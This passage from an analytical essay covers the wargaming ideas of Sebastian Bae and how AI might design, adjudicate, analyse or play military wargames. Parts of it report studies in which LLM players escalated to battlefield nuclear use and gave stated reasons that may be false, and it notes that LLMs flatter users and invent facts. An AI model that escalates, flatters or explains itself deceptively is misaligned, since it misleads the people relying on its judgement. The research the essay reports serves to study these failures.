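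The resemblance still gives Bae's design some support. He had already built a game in which being seen is usually the first step to being destroyed, and the war then produced many examples of this. But the resemblance doesn't confirm his numbers, and a war between large front-line armies is an uncertain guide to how small units scattered across islands would fight.

### Putting autonomy into the rules

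RAND's 2020 tactical experiment, whose authors did not include Bae, comes closer to testing autonomy. Tarraf and colleagues ran two company-level games between American and Russian forces, first a baseline game and then one with AI. The second game added remote-controlled and autonomous vehicles, with rules for what each kind could do and how the enemy could interfere with it, for instance by jamming.

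Opponents could exploit the weaknesses of remote-controlled vehicles more easily than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. This result partly follows from the rules, because the game includes jamming and remote-controlled vehicles need a radio link. The players' reaction is more informative. They sent the robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait. During play, officers and engineers also argued about what the robots could do, changed how they used them, and identified faults that would need fixing before commanders were likely to accept the machines.

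Littoral Commander would need rules of this kind before players could learn anything about autonomy from it. Its uncrewed boats would be a good place to start. Remote-controlled boats could stop whenever the Tactical Network was badly degraded. Autonomous boats would keep going, but the player who owned them would have to write their orders beforehand, such as "attack any ship within three hexagons", and could not change them until the network recovered.

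The designer would also have to decide how often the boats mistake a freighter for a warship. Some scenarios already have grey cubes for civilians, and the designer could use the Influence Meter to penalise mistakes. The error rate would be harder to settle. A teacher could use Bae's rule for militias, under which players argue about what an action could achieve and agree on the odds. For research, it would be better to run the game at several error rates, say one in 20, one in ten and one in four, and record when commanders stop releasing the boats. That point would be a finding even though the rates are assumptions.

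## What Bae says wargames teach and where AI fits in

Bae thinks players learn more from making many decisions than from a faithful simulation. In his July 2023 War on the Rocks essay, he writes that the main value of an educational wargame does not lie in "hyper-realistic adjudication or eye-catching visualization".

### Practice against a thinking opponent

Outside wargames, leaders seldom practise making decisions against an opponent. A field exercise such as Resolute Dragon has to demonstrate technology, train skills and bring units together, so its organisers script it. Bae thinks they should, but a script leaves most participants with little to decide. General David Berger, then commandant of the Marine Corps, had the same worry. In guidance quoted by Appleget and colleagues, he called the lack of practice against a thinking enemy arguably the "greatest deficiency" in the training of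 leaders.

In the October 2018 essay, Bae relied on competition because people who want to win notice patterns and invent tactics. He suggested tournaments with commemorative swords or challenge coins as prizes, and an online library of games in which an Army specialist in Georgia could play a Marine corporal in California. Senior leaders at the Pentagon would use the data to find creative problem-solvers.

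That last idea is hard to reconcile with his later point that failing in a game has few consequences. A corporal who knows that the Pentagon is watching has a reason to play safe. The problem is now practical, because the Pentagon has proposed using wargames to assess senior officers. PAXsims' *Simulation and gaming miscellany, 24 November 2026* (2026) reports Thomas Nagle's argument that a test with such high stakes should meet three standards. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS wants something close to Bae's competitions, but for generals. In a passage that Ainomugisha (2026) reprints in *Fight Club Monthly (October 2026 newsletter)*, he writes, "Make general officers fight each other," and calls for games at least quarterly and against the clock. The services could grade a few games and keep no record of the rest, so that officers could still fail in some games without it counting against them.

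### The rise and decline of TACWAR

The Marine Corps has tried to spread wargames through its units before. In the 1980s and 1990s it had four, known together as TACWAR. One of them, also called TACWAR, was for companies, while STEELTHRUST was for battalion staffs, LANDING FORCE for regimental and brigade staffs, and WARFARE for strategic problems. The Basic School, which trains new Marine officers, and the academy for staff non-commissioned officers taught with TACWAR from 1982. The Corps also sent the games to tactical units and paid for support staff and rooms.

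In the late 1990s, TACWAR gained expansions and extra modules while support for it gradually disappeared, and it eventually became too much work to play. Bae blames the pursuit of a single game that would do everything.

Both changes happened at about the same time, so the history doesn't show which did more damage. Full-time facilitators might have helped units cope with thick rulebooks, but without them units might have given up even simple games. The end of the Cold War may also have contributed. The Army's Dunn-Kempf game, which taught small-unit fighting against the Warsaw Pact, was in wide use only until 1997, according to Bae and Kearney.

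Their account of more recent efforts suggests that whether a unit keeps wargaming depends more on people than on rules. Somebody who plays wargames as a hobby usually starts the sessions. Some commanders think games are childish, and weapons qualifications and mandatory briefings compete for the time. The sessions stop when the enthusiast leaves for another post, typically after two or three years. Bae says he has seen this in countless units. Units often use simple commercial games such as Memoir '44, so complicated rules are unlikely to be the usual reason the sessions stop.

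### Five proposals

Bae's first proposal in 2023 was an annual fund for educational wargames in tactical units, which currently compete with analytical games for money. He also wanted the services to adapt good games from military schools for use in units, and to provide rooms and experts who stay when officers move on. Enlisted leaders would learn to run games for their own people. He wanted games in several media, combining tabletop methods with cloud computing and newer technology.

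The permanent experts are the most direct answer to TACWAR's decline. The proposal about enlisted leaders draws partly on Bae's years as a sergeant. In the 2022 interview for Air University's *Wild Blue Yonder on the Air*, he complained that wargaming was still almost entirely for officers, though about 90 percent of the force is enlisted. He would teach sergeants to run single-sheet decision games for their corporals. He also enjoys watching enlisted Marines play with "true bloodlust" against their officers.

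A logistics staff and an air squadron have different things to learn, so none of the five proposals is for a single standard game. But designing a game for one unit takes time. Bae's Georgetown students spent five months on Fight to the Fight, a game about moving forces by air and sea in the Indo-Pacific, before handing it to a Marine air group for further work.

*Forging Wargamers*, a book Bae edited in 2022, is about the shortage of people who can do such work. It grew out of a working group at the 2021 Connections conference, an annual meeting of professional wargamers. It covers how designers learn on the job, what sponsors need to know before they pay for a game, and how the Australian Defence College introduced wargaming. Bae regretted that it had no chapter by a teacher or commander who was new to games. Of the 12 to 18 students in his design course, he expects about a quarter to want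 more and only one or two to take a job in the field.

### Does the skill carry over to command?

Bae credits the success of the Naval War College's games between the world wars to their combination with coursework and fleet exercises. Even his best historical example therefore can't show what the games achieved on their own, which is why the formal research he finds lacking matters.

In the interview, Bae himself raised the critics' main question of how a game helps someone fight later. He said the question applies to all military education. That is fair, but the lack of proof that a lecture course improves command doesn't strengthen the case for a game. He put more hope in the work of Kate Kuehn at Marine Corps University, and said the services needed three or four people like her. Her article on ways to assess educational wargames appeared in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies (2021).

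The surveys Bae wants would mostly record what students believe they learned. A stronger test would be to have half of a group of companies play a weekly wargame for six months, then send all the companies into unscripted field exercises against a live opponent. The umpires would not know which companies had played. This would measure performance in exercises rather than in war, but it would be better evidence than admirals' memoirs.

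### Bae's remarks on AI

Bae's essays contain only a few sentences on AI in wargaming. In October 2018 he was enthusiastic about using it to search the records of many games and learn which tactics worked and which players solved problems in unusual ways. By July 2023 he was warier. He cited proposals for "AI-enabled wargaming" as a sign that wargaming had become a buzzword, but he also wrote in the same essay that open-source AI offered "interesting possibilities".

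Bae discussed changes in technology on Army Mad Scientist's podcast in October 2024. In 2025 he started a thread called "Let's talk AI and wargaming", which Rwizi's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* listed among ten notable items on the subject. But neither his essays nor the 2022 interview explains in detail which jobs he would give to a machine. His slides, *Approaching the Wargaming Event Horizon*, listed five problems in the field, including busy senior designers, few ways into the profession and little published material. All five were about people and access, and the remedies did not include AI.

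Bae's general argument implies that an AI tool is useful in an educational wargame if it gives people more decisions to make and discuss, and harmful if it takes those decisions away.

### Designing the game

Using AI to design games is the easiest use to reconcile with Bae's view, because the players still make every decision. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) describes a tool meant to automate much of the work of designing, setting up and running a game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest LLMs could write the news and intelligence reports players receive, prepare answers to their likely questions, and look for contradictions in a scenario before anyone plays it.

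A unit might then have its own game in much less than five months, but somebody would still have to know what was missing from the draft. *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming*, a set of slides from a British wargaming conference, warns that LLMs flatter their users' ideas and are bad at producing complete sets of anything. An inexperienced designer may not notice either fault. If software writes the first drafts, junior designers may also lose the work through which they learn to judge a draft, which could weaken the apprenticeship that Bae values.

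### Adjudicating the moves

LLM adjudication could ease the burden of rules that helped make TACWAR unplayable. *Back to the Basics in Wargaming* (Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield, 2025) describes an experiment in a few Army War College seminars in academic year 2026. The experiment was modeled on the "free" Kriegsspiel of 19th-century Prussia, in which an experienced umpire replaced the charts and tables, though good enough umpires were hard to find.

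The students spent three days wargaming a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Day one covered a six-month crisis, day two had two turns of a month each, and day three covered 72 hours of fighting in two turns. Each turn, the teams briefed their plans and submitted them in writing, usually in five to ten pages. The instructors gave both plans to an LLM, which identified where they collided and recommended an outcome. The instructors decided the results of large battles themselves and used the LLM only to work out the losses. It reported, for instance, that a landing in southern Taiwan had failed and that two Chinese brigades had lost about 70 percent of their strength. The instructors also corrected facts the LLM had invented. The students received a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes after the first oral results.

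The instructors called the game a success, and it did let students spend their time on plans instead of rules. But students got few repetitions, because long written plans allow only a few turns however fast the adjudication is. A less obvious problem is that the instructors had not told the LLM how to judge a plan. It used three criteria, including the balance between risk and decisiveness, that happened to resemble the college's curriculum. Students, who were also using an LLM to help write their plans, could therefore do well by writing what the course had taught, even though a human opponent might punish a textbook plan.

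Results elsewhere also support keeping people in charge. NATO JWC's *From Strategy to Code* describes a NATO pilot in which an AI system playing a whole game alone produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. Its adjudication improved when the designers put the rules into a structured format. AFCEA reports that an LLM-based tool at Johns Hopkins returns results in about a minute, but that the staff do not expect it to replace older methods. A quick result is most useful to a teacher like Bae if the class can then ask how the tool reached it.

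### Analysing the results

According to Compton and colleagues, Global 21, the Naval War College's 700-player game, used simulation models to help determine which ships each side could find and track, and an AI system called MAGE to search the game's records for findings. The analysts kept MAGE's findings separate from their own, then compared the two.

The AI tools had trouble recognising which individual decisions mattered and telling important events from unimportant ones. This supports Bae's emphasis on human decisions, but it also gives reason for caution about his 2018 hope that AI could pick out the creative players. The tools did not save labour either. The college needed more staff, computers and space, and some players had to make tactical decisions while the simulation was running.

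Compton and colleagues also warn that designers may start to arrange a game's turns around the time a model takes to run. But they had reason to accept some of these problems, because the Pacific Fleet wanted results it could apply to real operations, so accurate combat outcomes mattered. Bae's low opinion of hyper-realism concerns educational games and shouldn't be applied to every analytical game.

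### Playing a side

AI players are the hardest use of AI to reconcile with Bae's definition of a wargame, which includes human decisions. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models. The experts and the models played American officials in a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for a new AI weapon, then responded after it killed Chinese militia by mistake.

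GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. When the researchers had a model write out a team's discussion, the imaginary players agreed with one another to a degree the researchers call "farcical". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the decisions.

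These models are now old, but tests of newer ones have not resolved the question. In *AI Arms and Influence (2026)*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had more recent models play each other in simulated nuclear crises. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* identifies them as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Models used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were very rare, and King's College London's *Shall we play a game* counts only one that a model chose deliberately.

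League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their AI players, acting as two nuclear states with a border dispute, avoided war in the first version of the game and again after Red received tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the games' objectives cause the escalation, while Panda and Reddie point to training texts that contain far more about threats than about backing down.

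League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so the cause remains unclear. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the type of move separately. Giving human teams the same instructions would also help, because people told to win a dispute may escalate too.

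Panda and Reddie conclude that games between AI players are evidence about AI models, not about how people would fight. League and Dawson agree, but argue that people will increasingly make such decisions with AI, so designers should study people and AI together. That is a good reason to add an AI adviser to a game like RAND's, where people had to guess what Laoshi would do, but a weaker reason to remove the people from the game.

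In educational games, the AI only has to be a worthwhile opponent. Wargaming Weekly, in *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?*, accepts AI opponents in these games but not in analytical ones. But a predictable opponent would teach little. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. League and Dawson also warn that an LLM's stated reasons can be false, which would spoil the discussion after play, when Bae wants each side to explain its choices.

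### Cheaper games for more people

The best argument for accepting these faults is that many people cannot play at all. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross say a typical government analytical game costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Good players are busy, and Chinese or Russian officials are almost impossible to recruit. They propose AI role-players trained in each country's doctrine and "even strategic culture", so that every military student could plan with an AI ally and fight an AI enemy.

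They also criticise human designers for often starting games with China ready for war and the United States out of position. AI could produce many starting points with little effort, and organisers could run several short games instead of one that is "too big to fail". That would help with Bae's complaint that a single game is a single data point. Jensen also co-wrote the chapter on social science in Bae's *Forging Wargamers*.

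The three are too optimistic when they write that the only barriers are imagination and a reluctant bureaucracy. Global 21 needed more people and equipment, and the models that ignored "pacifist" and "sociopath" would have poorly represented a country's strategic culture. Tadross also works for Scale AI, which sells AI services to the government. But a class with laptops needs far less than a fleet does, and current models may play a role better than the 2024 models did.

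Bae can already reach more people cheaply with a short paper game that a sergeant can print and cut out. The game still needs an opponent and someone who knows how to run it. An AI system could fill both roles for a Marine whose unit has just lost its only wargaming enthusiast, but it could not persuade a commander who thinks games are childish to set aside the time.
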